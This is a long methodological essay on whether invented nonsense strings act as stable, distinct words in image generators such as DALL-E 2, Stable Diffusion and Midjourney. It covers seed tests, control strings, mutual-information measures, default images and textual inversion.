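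Fraser then checked the perfect scorers for contamination, meaning that the string already had a meaning the model could have learned. He searched for each string on the web, looked for places, species, products or cultural references with that name, and compared them with the images. He rejected four of the seven phonestheme strings:

- "drudgea" gave news imagery, which he traced to the Drudge Report, a news website;
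- "skogum" gave forests, and "skog" is Swedish for "forest";
- "groomus" gave weddings and grooming;
- "crashor" is "crash" with an ending attached.

Both random strings with perfect scores also turned out to have a meaning. Gopis are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna in Hindu tradition, and Coxen's fig parrot is an Australian bird. The consonant string was "wtxmtb", whose result Fraser attributed to a quirk of CLIP. The three remaining phonestheme strings were "snudgeoid", which gave robot-like figures, "crashax", which gave dune buggies, and "broomix", which gave a character in the style of Franco-Belgian comics.

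The check was worth doing, but Fraser applied it unevenly. He rejected "crashor" and "groomus" because each contains a complete English word, yet he kept "crashax", which contains "crash", and "broomix", which contains "broom". Applied consistently, the rule would leave only "snudgeoid". He also checked only the strings with perfect scores, so the group means may include many strings with existing meanings. A string with an existing meaning isn't new, but it can still be stable. If "skogum" gives forests on every seed, it passes the seed test whether or not it already meant that.

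The check left 3 of the 200 phonestheme strings (1.5%), 1 of the 50 consonant strings (2%) and none of the random strings. Fraser dismisses the consonant string, "wtxmtb", as accidental, since a 2% rate of accidental success would produce one among 50 strings. The same rate would produce four among the 200 phonestheme strings, one more than remained. The three remaining strings therefore add little to his evidence for an effect of phonesthemes, which comes from the group means.

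The 25 strings that end in "ix" had a mean Purity@1 of 0.295, the lowest of Fraser's eight endings. Fraser calls "ix" arguably the strongest phonestheme in his data because "broomix" resembled a character from *Asterix*, but that striking example is misleading about the ending as a whole.

### Strings chosen because they looked stable

A string that scores highest in a large search probably does so partly because of lucky seeds. Suppose 100 strings each produce some concept in 60% of their images. If a researcher looks at four images per string, about 13 strings will show their concept all four times, because 0.6⁴ is about 0.13. Those 13 are no better than the other 87, and on new seeds they will show their concept in around 60% of images.

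Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of this kind in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a study of social stereotypes. They prepared 4,705 scenes with prompts that left some attribute open, such as "A mover helping with relocation", which does not give the mover's gender. They generated images with Qwen-Image on three seeds and kept the 1,831 scenes in which at least one of two AI judges found a lean towards the stereotype. They then ran 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones on three new seeds.

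| Scenes leaning towards the stereotype, according to one judge | Original seeds | New seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept scenes | 86.6% | 61.2% |
| Rejected scenes | 0% | 8.7% |

Most of the difference between kept and rejected scenes remained on new seeds, so most of it was real. But only 66% of the kept scenes that had leaned towards the stereotype on the original seeds did so again. The prompts were ordinary English, so these percentages don't carry over to invented strings. The same method can still be used for invented strings, by choosing them on one set of seeds, counting on another, and reporting how many strings the search covered.

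A result on sixteen seeds is less likely to be luck than a result on three. But Fraser chose his three strings by their scores on seeds 1000 to 1015 and reports no second run on other seeds, so those scores could still be partly luck. Testing each string on sixteen new seeds would take only 48 images. The same objection applies even more strongly to the strings from DALL-E 2.

### CLIP as a judge of images

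Fraser's method of comparing images is somewhat circular. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to steer its images, and he used CLIP's image encoder to compare them. He names the same version, ViT-L/14, for both, and OpenAI trained the two encoders together to give matching text and images similar vectors. If the text encoder gives a string an unusual vector, the generator may add visual features that correspond to it, and the image encoder may be especially sensitive to those features. The string could then score higher than it would with an unrelated image encoder, even if people saw nothing in common between the pictures.

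The circularity is only partial because Purity@1 compares images with each other, not with the string, so images must resemble one another in some respect to score well. Recalculating Purity@1 with an image network trained without captions, such as DINOv2, would show how much the scores depend on CLIP and would not require new images.

An earlier experiment with invented words gives a reason to make that check. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) built 648 nonsense words from letters whose sounds people associate with sharp or round shapes, such as "kitaki" (sharp) and "bodubo" (round). They asked Stable Diffusion for "a 3D rendering of a [string] shaped object" and used CLIP to place the results on a scale from round to sharp. When they compared one word of each type, the "sharp" word scored as sharper 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

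People did much worse than CLIP with the same kind of word. Seventy-five participants matched pairs of images to the two words used to generate them, and they were right 55% of the time. For the well-known pair "kiki" and "bouba", another hundred participants were right 73% of the time. Both results were significantly better than guessing. The CLIP score averaged several images per word, so we can't use the gap between 74% and 55% to measure CLIP's bias. But CLIP can evidently separate groups of images by differences that people find hard to use.

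### What blind human labels would add

Fraser wrote the descriptions of robots, dune buggies and comic characters himself, knowing both the strings and his hypothesis. He acknowledges that Purity@1 doesn't directly measure whether people would agree that a string's images depict the same thing, and that human evaluation would strengthen his results.

In a blind test, raters would see the images one at a time, mixed with images from control strings, without being told which string produced each one. They would name the main thing in each image or say they could not recognise one. If they called all 16 "crashax" images dune buggies, the 81% lower limit would apply to a concept rather than just a resemblance. Their labels for the control images would also provide the base rate for dune buggies, which the experiment lacks.

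Raters' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of images was more varied. With four images per set, people were right 30% of the time when the question didn't name an attribute and 82.5% when it did. With eight images per set, they were right only 53.3% of the time even when the attribute was named, but asking them to count the variations first raised this to 77.9%. So "Do these 16 pictures look alike?" would be a poor question. A rater might say yes because the backgrounds match, even though the animal changes, or no because the poses differ, even though the animal stays the same.

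Image vectors have the same problem. The automatic scores that Albuquerque and colleagues tested agreed with people about 65% of the time, rising to around 80% when the two sets differed more. One of the image networks was good at spotting near-identical images but did poorly when the same animal appeared against a different background.

Newer AI systems can answer questions about pictures and are cheap enough to label thousands of them. Dai and colleagues compared ratings from two such systems with the average ratings of twelve people who did not know which prompt had produced each image. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.78 overall. Both were 0.84 for attributes that are easy to see, such as gender, but they fell to 0.51 and 0.60 for the rest. A CLIP-based score correlated only weakly with the two systems' ratings (0.22 and 0.25), while the correlation between the two systems was 0.45. Birds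 and vegetables are easy to see, so such a system may be adequate for labeling them if people check a sample.

Even good judges can disagree about how often something appears. In another part of the same study, two AI judges classified the same images as showing the stereotype, its opposite or "neither". One found the stereotype in 52.5% of the images and the other in 37.0%, mainly because the second chose "neither" more often. A confidence interval based on the number of seeds does not account for disagreement between judges, so researchers should report each judge's share separately.

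### When a generator hardly varies

A string that gives the same concept on every seed is more impressive if the generator's images usually vary a lot between seeds. Averages over many prompts are a poor guide to this variation. *VisualPrompter* (2025) compared five seeds on more than a thousand prompts and found that the choice of seed had almost no effect on scores for how well the images matched the text. A seed that suits one prompt may not suit another, so these effects can cancel out in an average even when individual strings give different subjects from seed to seed.

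Some fast generators produce surprisingly similar images from a single prompt across seeds. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) show this for SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell in *It's Never Too Late*. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in distilled models, which developers train to reproduce a slower model's results in a few steps. Given nearly any nonsense string, such a model might produce the same subject on every seed.

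Researchers need a second baseline, which is how often the images from a single control string show the same concept. The base rate for birds does not measure this, because one control string might always give a chair and another a castle. If most control strings give the same concept in 15 images out of 16, a tested string that does so is not unusual, and a search through enough strings will easily find one that gives birds every time.

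Images can also be too similar to support the claim that a string works as a word. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, studied prompts that give almost the same picture on every seed. When they compared four images per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, these collapsed prompts differed clearly from normal ones. The collapsed prompts were concentrated among training examples on which the model made unusually small errors, which fits earlier evidence that generators can memorise and reproduce training images.

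A string that produced the same bird on the same branch from every seed would have a perfect stability score, but it might only be retrieving one memorised picture. It might also be triggering a default image, though *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that Midjourney's default images changed with the seed and kept only some of their motifs. The word "bird" fixes the kind of animal but lets the species, pose and background vary. Researchers can check whether an invented string does the same by recording both what changes and what stays the same between seeds.

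## Does each string have its own meaning, or do all share a fallback?

A string needs distinctness as well as stability across seeds, which means that the concept in the images depends on which string is in the prompt. Without distinctness, the images could be stable only because the model gives every unknown string the same default image. The sexton in Lewis's example would be just as consistent if he hung one lantern every night, whatever the British were doing, but Paul Revere would learn nothing about the British from it.

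The same problem arises in research on AI agents that develop their own signals. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) notes that an agent describes an input consistently when its messages for that input vary little. Low variation doesn't show whether the agent uses a different message for each input.

### Distinctness in bits

Information theory has a measure that separates stability from distinctness. Let S be the string in the prompt and C the concept in the image, as the rule J classifies it. Distinctness is the mutual information between the two:

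I(S;C) = H(C) − H(C|S)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. If the concepts have probabilities p(c), then H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c). If the same concept always appears, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally frequent concepts give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

H(C) is the entropy of the concepts in the images from all the strings pooled together. H(C|S) is the entropy that remains once the string is known, calculated by averaging the entropy of the concepts in each string's images. If every string is stable across seeds, H(C|S) is low. The difference between H(C) and H(C|S) measures how much knowing the string helps to predict the concept.

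The table applies the formula to four strings that occur equally often.

| What the strings produce | Entropy over all images | Average entropy within a string | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fallback picture for all four | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each string's own concept, every time | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each string's own concept half the time, otherwise the fallback | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
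| Any of four concepts at random, whatever the string | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

If each string produces its own concept half the time and the fallback otherwise, the fallback makes up half of all images and each of the four concepts one eighth. The overall entropy is then ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits. Each string has two equally likely outcomes, so its own entropy is 1 bit. Subtracting this from the overall entropy leaves 1 bit of distinctness.

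A seed test measures only the entropy within a string, which is zero for both a perfect vocabulary and a single fallback. Distinctness alone can't separate a single fallback from pure noise, because it is zero for both. Researchers should therefore publish both within-string entropy and distinctness.

Distinctness can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of strings, which is 2 bits for four strings and about 6.6 bits for a hundred. If a hundred strings were divided equally among four pictures, and each string always produced its assigned picture, distinctness would be 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits for four concepts with 25 synonyms each, so distinctness alone can't tell synonyms from fallbacks. Matched control strings can help tell them apart. If random nonsense strings produce the same four pictures, those pictures are probably what the model draws when the prompt gives it little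 information.

### Ways to get the wrong number

Small samples make strings seem more distinct than they are. With one image per string, the entropy within each string is always zero, so all the variety in the collection counts as distinctness. Suppose four strings each produce any of four concepts at random, so the true value is 0. With four images per string, the calculation gives about 0.5 bits on average, and with sixteen it still gives about 0.1 bits. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the images among the strings many times and recalculate each time to estimate what chance alone would produce.

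Pooling different contexts can have the opposite effect, hiding real differences between strings. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* describes an agent that changes its action in response to another agent's messages. If the rewards vary at random, those changes can cancel out on average, and a mutual information score calculated from the averages misses them. Similarly, one string might give birds in cartoons and fish in photographs, while another does the reverse. The two strings would look identical if all the images were pooled, so distinctness should first be calculated within each context.

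The same formula already has a different use in evaluating image generators. The Inception Score is a common measure of how realistic and varied a generator's images are. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) shows that the logarithm of this score is also a mutual information, but between the image and the label a classifier gives it. Because the score ignores the prompt, *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) argues that it isn't sufficient for models that work from a given condition. A generator that ignored its prompts and drew a clear picture of a random object each time could score very well, although its strings would have no distinctness.

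The result also depends on the categories behind J, and some pictures may not fit any category. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, use degrees of similarity instead. With X for the images and T for the prompts, they divide the variety in a model's output like this:

H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T)

These entropies come from the similarity of every pair of images and every pair of prompts. H(X|T) is the variety the model adds by itself when the prompts are alike, and I(X;T) is the variety that comes from differences between prompts. If similarity is 1 for pairs with the same concept or string and 0 for all others, the equation becomes the formula for distinctness.

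An example from Jalali and colleagues shows why total variety is a poor guide. DALL-E 3 drew one set of dogs and birds with many breeds under similar prompts, and another with the same dog and bird in different scenes under varied prompts. The set with varied scenes got higher diversity scores when the prompts were ignored, but the set with many breeds did better on the new scores. Jalali and colleagues focus mainly on the variety the model adds, whereas a test of strings needs I(X;T). Like other similarity scores, I(X;T) can be high because of colours alone.

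### Ten recurring pictures in Midjourney

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, seems to have fallbacks. For *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (CHI conference, 2026), Hannu Simonen and four colleagues wrote 130 prompts that they expected to produce default images. These included invented names ("Tzivani Rhekai"), corrupted words ("greamylt"), web addresses, abbreviations ("bcd"), and Finnish and Tagalog words. Ten were glitch tokens, which are known to cause odd behaviour in language models. The researchers preferred prompts that did not appear in a search of 5.8 billion image-caption pairs of the kind used in training.

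They ran the prompts on Midjourney 6.1, always with the seed 123456, and turned off the settings that add artistic flair or surprise. Two of the researchers then sorted the images into groups by eye. They found ten pictures that recurred across unrelated prompts and gave them names such as "Lady-Birdhead", "Psychedelic-Eye" and "Fantasy-Castle".

A text-to-image model could produce the same image for the Tagalog words "bata" ("child"), "aso" ("dog") and "apoy" ("fire"). A test of distinctness on those images would give the words 0 bits, even though they have separate meanings for millions of people.

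The sorting has some weaknesses. The two researchers were looking for repeats, and they started every prompt from the same noise, which can itself make images look alike. Testing ordinary English words with the same starting noise would have shown how much of the resemblance came from it. The researchers also left out purely random strings such as "aölkjnewjbtn" because users seldom type them, although these are among the most important inputs for claims about invented strings.

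Many of the recurring motifs were women and animals, and most of the animals were birds. If a nonsense string produced birds in Midjourney, that would therefore be weak evidence that the string means "bird", unless other nonsense strings produced birds much less often.

### What the 4.84% measures

Simonen and colleagues next looked for default images in ordinary use. They analysed 757,728 images from Midjourney's channels on the chat platform Discord, after removing enlarged copies, variations of earlier images and non-square images. They considered only prompts shorter than 25 characters.

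The researchers used CLIP to turn each image into a vector and then applied hierarchical clustering, which sorts items into nested groups by similarity. Images in a cluster may be alike because many users typed "cat", not because the model fell back on a default, so the researchers kept only clusters whose prompts scored at least 0.5 for variety of wording and no more than 0.3 for similarity in meaning. This left 4,715 clusters with 36,243 images, which the paper gives as 4.84% of the dataset, although the image counts work out at 4.78%.

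The researchers warn that the percentage does not measure how common default images are on Midjourney. They chose short prompts because these were more likely to produce defaults, and different thresholds would have given a different total. Most users had random seeds, which could have hidden other defaults by making them look less alike. The short prompts would raise the figure and any hidden defaults would lower it, so it isn't clear whether the true rate is higher or lower.

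Researchers studying invented strings need to know how often an unknown string produces a default image. The 4.84% figure doesn't measure this, because the dataset also contains short prompts in plain English.

Some of the clusters may not be defaults. Half of them contain five images or fewer, and a collection of this size has about 287 billion possible pairs, so a few close matches between unrelated prompts would be unsurprising. The same picture can also reasonably suit prompts that differ in wording and meaning, as "eternity" and "ambition" might both suggest an endless staircase. The evidence for defaults is stronger in the largest clusters, which contain up to 100 images and stayed the same when the researchers varied the settings in smaller trials.

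None of the ten pictures from the first experiment appeared in the large collection. Simonen and colleagues expected this, because they had used one fixed seed and most Midjourney users had not.

### Meaningless strings that pass other tests

The researchers also checked what happened to default images when they changed one thing at a time. These were small experiments, judged by eye.

| Change | Effect |
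|---|---|
| A different seed | Different default images with some shared motifs |
| Added style words, such as "in the style of cubism" | A new appearance with the same motif |
| Two default-producing strings together | Still default images |
| All 20 strings from one category together | The ten known default images became rare |
| The string placed in a longer prompt with known words | The known words determined the picture |
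| Midjourney 6.0 instead of 6.1 | Very similar default images |
| Midjourney 5.1 or 5.2 | More surreal or abstract images with similar motifs |

"Kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, kept its default motif both in cubist style and in oil on canvas. Someone who found the string without knowing Finnish might have thought it had a meaning that survived a change of context. Critics also used style words when testing the DALL-E 2 strings. The match between versions 6.0 and 6.1 could similarly look like transfer to a second model, although the prompts had no evident meaning in either version.

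A motif that persists across styles is evidence that a string has its own meaning only if the motifs of control strings persist less often. Suppose a string produces a bird in 80% of images across five styles, and control strings produce their own motifs in 75%. The tested string is then barely more consistent than other nonsense strings. Counting only birds among the controls could miss this, because a control string could have a castle as its default and produce it in every style. Tests across sibling versions of a model need the same comparison, because those versions may share training data and therefore defaults.

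If each control string consistently produced a different motif, the strings would not share a fallback and might each have a meaning, as in the table of random meanings. Researchers therefore need to record both how consistently each control string produces its motif and how many different motifs appear across the strings.

The seed result is harder to interpret. The project page for *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* describes the defaults as stable in motif and style across seeds. The paper's experiment supports a weaker claim, since the researchers write that one might not associate the images from different seeds with each other. A string that produces a default image could pass the seed test if its images only have to fit a broad category such as "portrait with an animal", but it might fail if they have to fit a narrow one such as "woman with a bird's head".

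The choice of seeds also affects a distinctness test. Suppose a model draws one of four default pictures for any unknown string, and the seed determines which. If a researcher runs four strings, each on a different seed, every string gives a different picture and distinctness is 2 bits. If the researcher runs every string on all four seeds, the strings all give the same four pictures and distinctness is 0. Fraser used the same 16 seeds for every string, so a shared default would have tended to lower Purity@1, his count of matches between images from the same string.

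Longer prompts separated the default-producing strings from ordinary words more clearly. "Raven" normally adds a raven to a scene, but these strings often added nothing when the prompt also contained words the model could use. The rest of the prompt can still make a string seem to have worked. For a survey of 48 people, the researchers took a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head and replaced "raven" with "greagoft". The resulting picture looked almost as if it could contain a raven. Participants saw it beside the original prompt and rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 for a different image from an unaltered prompt and 2.4 for a purely default image.

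The birdlike shape in that picture isn't enough to show that "greagoft" means a bird. The shape could have come from the rest of the prompt or from Midjourney's tendency to draw birds for unknown input. Replacing "greagoft" with other nonsense strings would show whether it contributed anything, but wouldn't distinguish between those two explanations.

### Many strings, many pictures

In Midjourney, several unrelated prompts can produce variations of one default image, and one prompt can produce several different defaults. Simonen and colleagues contrast this with a "secret language", in which they would expect each prompt to have its own picture. They suggest that Midjourney's methods for varying its images may contribute to this pattern. They had no access to the model and couldn't rule out other features of the platform, such as hidden rewriting of prompts.

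English has synonyms and ambiguous words, so a language doesn't have to match words to concepts one-to-one. But knowing an English word usually narrows down the concept a great deal, and two words picked at random usually mean different things. Mutual information measures how much a string narrows down the concept, so it can distinguish a vocabulary from a shared fallback without requiring a separate concept for every string.

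Daras and Dimakis linked their four printed strings from DALL-E 2 to birds, vegetables, bugs and seafood, and a single default picture can't account for all of those. Several defaults might, if the researchers tried many strings and kept one for each subject. Running a hundred matched control strings on the same seeds would have tested this. If thirty of them had also produced birds, there would have been little reason to call "Apoploe vesrreaitais" DALL-E 2's word for "bird", however reliably it produced birds.

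## Does the meaning survive a change of prompt?

An invented string can produce a concept more often than its controls in one prompt but not in another, because the text encoder processes each prompt as a whole. Context stability is the degree to which a string keeps adding the same concept when the rest of the prompt changes.

### The context contrast

The measure is a difference between two shares from the same context:

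context contrast = p(concept | context[string]) − p(concept | context[control])

The control share is an average over many matched control strings. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, for a string whose proposed meaning is "bird".

| Context | Birds with the tested string | Birds with control strings | Context contrast | Birds with the word "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a painting of [string] | 30 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 70 points | 38 of 40 |
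| a 3D render of [string] | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2.5 points | 36 of 40 |
| a painting of [string] in a nest | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 5 points | 40 of 40 |

The string passes in "a painting of" and fails in "a 3D render of". The English word still gives a bird in 36 of 40 images with the second prompt, so the model can make 3D renders of birds. The string's fall from 70 points to 2.5 has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance differences between seeds could explain a fall of 15 points but can't plausibly explain this one.

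The tested string produces birds most often with the nest prompt, in 90% of images, but this is almost useless as evidence because control strings produce birds 85% of the time with the same prompt. Without the controls, this prompt would have seemed to provide the best evidence.

Researchers should report every context separately, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. The contrasts for "a painting of" and "a 3D render of" average about 36 points. A string with 36 points in both contexts might be a weak word, whereas the string in the table means "bird" only in paintings.

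### Style words and the strings from DALL-E 2

The bird string produced something that flies, sometimes an insect, in every style Daras and Dimakis showed. But they reported no control strings in those styles, and a default image can also keep its motif when the style words change, as some did in Midjourney.

Benjamin Hilton, the research analyst who disputed the claim on Twitter, got worse results with "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", the string said to mean bugs. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* (2022) reports that adding "3D render" to the string produced sea-related pictures, and that a cartoon prompt produced pictures of grandmothers. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* (2022) describes the sea pictures as showing undersea creatures and rocks.

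As far as the two accounts show, he ran no control strings either, but controls matter less for a failure than for a success. The context contrast can't be higher than the tested string's own share, so if the pictures contain no bugs when "3D render" is in the prompt, the contrast for bugs is zero or below, whatever the controls produce. Controls would still help explain the sea creatures, which might appear in 3D renders of many nonsense strings.

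The bugs string was easy to challenge, since Daras and Dimakis had reported bugs in only about half of its images. If that rate held in every style, four images in a row would contain no bugs about 6% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.1%. Neither account gives the number of images Hilton generated. The other half of the original images were mostly of animals, so a broad meaning such as "animal" could also cover the undersea creatures, though not the grandmothers.

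Hilton was less skeptical about the bird string. HotHardware quotes him as finding it "definitely weird" that the string gave birds every time, and concluding that there was "for sure something to this". His testimony is useful because he is a critic, but it concerns stability across seeds, not styles.

### Daras's reply

Daras answered that the hidden vocabulary seemed robust "in easy and sometimes neutral prompts but not in hard ones", according to HotHardware. He suggested that the strings may give the generator low confidence, so small changes push it in random directions. He conceded that "vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts and not in others, a caveat the paper had not given for that string. He also argued that the strings are an adversarial attack, which does not have to work every time, and that unpredictable behaviour one time in ten would still be a massive problem for security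 and interpretability.

Distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones could defend the vocabulary claim, but only if hard prompts are identified by how well ordinary nouns work in them, not by where the invented strings fail. "3D render" and "cartoon" seem unlikely to qualify as hard. Daras and Dimakis presented DALL-E 2 as able to draw a named concept in different styles, and their own cartoon prompt for the bird string produced birds.

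The reply would be more convincing if rare nouns such as "nightjar" lost their meaning in 3D renders as often as the invented strings do. Neither HotHardware nor Vice reports that anyone made this comparison.

If a small change in the prompt changes a string's images unpredictably, the string isn't contributing a consistent meaning as a word would, even if it gives the same picture on every seed when used alone. Low confidence may well explain these failures, but they still count against the claim that the strings form a consistent vocabulary.

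The argument about adversarial attacks replaces the vocabulary claim with a claim about robustness. An attacker who wants a forbidden picture can choose the prompt and needs only one that works. A prompt that works on one seed in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A word also has to work in contexts that other people choose. Daras may be right that the strings are a security problem, but Hilton's tests would still count against calling them words.

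### How well ordinary words keep their meaning

DALL-E 2 also handles ordinary words oddly, so the standard for invented strings has to allow for that. Rassin and colleagues wrote 17 prompts around expressions with two senses and generated 12 images for each. DALL-E 2 drew both senses in about 80% of the images. For "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of the 12 images showed both the animal and the wooden club.

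Context caused most of this doubling. Only "bass" and "date" produced both senses on their own, while the other expressions had a strong default sense. Adding words that suited the other sense brought it into the picture without removing the default. The doubling became rare when the prompt specified the sense, as in "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium".

Hilton's tests showed a different fault, because the bugs disappeared from the picture, whereas the bat stayed and a club appeared as well. The 80% is also not a typical rate for English nouns, because Rassin and colleagues designed their prompts to provoke the problem.

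Their control prompts are a good model for the context contrast. To check whether "gold" in "a fish and a gold ingot" was also colouring the fish, they ran "a fish and an ingot". The fish was golden in all 12 images from the original prompt and in none from the control. Across six such pairs, the misplaced property appeared in 97.2% of images with the critical word and 15.2% without it, a contrast of 82 points. In another ten pairs, a noun changed a different object. For example, "a zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing. The change appeared in 92.5% of images with the critical noun and 6.6% without it.

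The controls matter because DALL-E 2 adds familiar details unprompted. Rassin and colleagues point out that a basket in the picture for "a basketball near groceries" might come from the groceries. Another of their prompts, "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", does not contain "crane" or any other ambiguous noun, but it produced a construction crane as well as a bird. "A bird and a construction site" did not have this effect. If a prompt like this included a nonsense string, we could wrongly attribute to the string an object that the other words had evoked.

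In *Follow the Flow* (2025), Kaplan, Toker and colleagues traced how words influence each other inside the text encoder, which produces a vector for each token after processing the whole prompt. They kept the vectors for one word or fixed expression, replaced all the others with vectors for filler tokens, and generated an image from the result. They then did the same for the word or expression encoded alone. If the vectors for "reflection" give a picture with a lake when they come from "tree reflection in the lake", but not when "reflection" is the whole prompt, then information must have flowed from "lake" into "reflection".

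This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (about 11%) in FLUX-schnell, an openly available generator, and in 17% of pairs in another model, Sana. These figures are rough, because an AI system judged the images and agreed with people on only 81% of a sample of such cases. Much of the flow is harmless, since words have to influence each other for a prompt to make sense. Kaplan and colleagues excluded misspellings and rare words, so their results apply to the ordinary words that set the pass mark and can't be used to predict how invented strings would behave.

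Information passing between the words of a prompt sometimes distorts a word's meaning. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that people considered unambiguous but that had produced the wrong sense of a word, such as a prompt about bats at a baseball stadium. FLUX-schnell got 94% of them wrong and FLUX-dev 79%. In 93% of cases, the word's own vectors already carried the wrong sense. Replacing those vectors with ones from a short phrase such as "bats fly" reduced the error rates to 14% for FLUX-schnell and 20% for FLUX-dev.

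The same replacement could show at which stage an invented string loses its concept. If adding "3D render" to the prompt removes the birds, a researcher can encode the string alone and insert its vectors into the longer prompt's encoding. If the birds return, the style words changed the string's encoding. If they don't, the image network probably failed to use the string.

This would be harder in a generator that relies on CLIP, as DALL-E 2 did. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP's text encoder, 55% of the words and expressions had no single token whose vector could produce them, compared with 11% in FLUX. The vector at the closing marker carried most of the information and, by itself, produced an image that matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full set of vectors. With so much of the prompt blended into one vector, a researcher can't easily replace just the string's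 part.

Nano-Banana, a newer model from Google, did better on the 110 prompts, with an error rate of 26%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the prompts had already produced errors in other models. The test also differed, because Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the vectors. They instead replaced the misleading cue, for example by changing the baseball stadium to a football stadium, and counted an error only if the new prompt gave the right sense and the original did not. The rate rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading cue. A test of invented strings should therefore vary their position in the prompt as well as the words around them.

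Some recent image networks may not need the text encoder to combine information across words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) describes experiments with word vectors that contain no information from the rest of the prompt. In its examples, the models still drew the right scenes for two prompts that had the same words in different orders. For simple prompts, token identities were enough, without positions. A researcher could use this method to keep an invented string's vectors the same in every prompt, so that any change in its concept would have to arise in the image network. The study also notes that putting a word in quotation marks changes its vector, so even punctuation can change the context.

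### Pseudo-words trained for new prompts

Researchers can also create a new noun for an image generator on purpose. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced a method called textual inversion, which starts with three to five pictures of something, such as a particular toy. They reserved a placeholder, S*, and searched for a vector to put in its place at the entrance to the text encoder. The generator itself did not change. They call the result a pseudo-word, and the search can be written as:

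v* = arg min over v of E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖²]

Here z_t is a compressed version of one of the pictures with noise ε added, t is the stage in the noising process, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The prompt y contains S*, and c(y) is its encoding, which depends on v. The search looks for the v that minimizes the unchanged network's average error in estimating the noise, across pictures, noise and prompts. It usually took 5,000 steps, or about two hours. The prompts were chosen at random from neutral ones such as "A photo of S*" and "A rendition of S*", so v had to work in more than one context during the search.

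Gal and colleagues then used the pseudo-words in prompts outside this training set, including "A photo of S* on the moon", "An oil painting of S*" and "Elmo holding a S*". In many of the published pictures, the object is recognisable in its new setting. For most prompts, though, the researchers picked the best of 16 images by hand, so the pictures show that a pseudo-word can keep its meaning in a new context but not how often it does.

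Their scores don't settle this either. They measured likeness to the original object on images from "A photo of S*", and used the new prompts to measure how well the images matched the rest of the text, without S*, so a picture of an empty moon could score well. The scores did show a trade-off. Vectors close to those of real words were easier to use in new prompts but lost details of the object. Vectors far from them kept more detail, but the rest of the prompt had much less effect on the image.

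A pseudo-word can also outweigh the other words in a prompt. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) tracked pseudo-words for a human face. As training went on, the encodings of complex prompts became more like those of simple prompts with the same pseudo-word, as if the other words mattered less and less.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, attribute much of the problem to the length of the learned vectors, which was often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for the model's own tokens. The encoder adds a small vector to each token to mark its position, but this makes little difference to a very long token vector. Each layer also adds an update of limited size, which barely changes a long vector's direction, so the surrounding words have little effect on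 it. A prompt for a painting of the user's dog in a Santa hat might then produce the dog without the hat.

A test of an invented string that supposedly means "dog" should also check whether the string makes the model omit other things in the prompt, such as a hat, since counting dogs alone would miss this. Researchers can compare how often the hat appears when the prompt contains the string and when it contains the word "dog" instead. Hilton's tests found the opposite problem, in which the images lost the string's supposed concept.

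Kim and colleagues fixed the vector's length at the average for real tokens and trained only its direction. They tested this method on 40 prompts with four seeds each. The table compares it with ordinary textual inversion and with vectors they shortened only after training. The scores measure similarity, not the percentage of successful images, and higher is better.

| Method | Likeness to subject, SDXL | Match to prompt, SDXL | Likeness to subject, SANA 1.5 (1.6B) | Match to prompt, SANA 1.5 (1.6B) |
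|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.480 | 0.621 |
| Vectors shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.253 | 0.655 |
| Only the direction trained | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.744 |

On SDXL, the new method followed prompts much better but lost some likeness to the subject. On SANA, a newer generator with a language model as its text encoder, it followed prompts better with almost no loss of likeness. Shortening the vectors after training damaged the likeness on both models.

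Pseudo-words show that a generator can use a noun that never appeared in its training captions in new prompts, with moderate success. This makes the idea of a hidden vocabulary less far-fetched, but it isn't evidence that DALL-E 2 had one. Textual inversion can produce any vector, while a person typing letters can only combine the vectors the model already has for its subword tokens. Nobody trained "vicootes" to mean vegetables in varied prompts, so there was less reason to expect it to keep that meaning in a "3D render" prompt than there would be for a pseudo-word.

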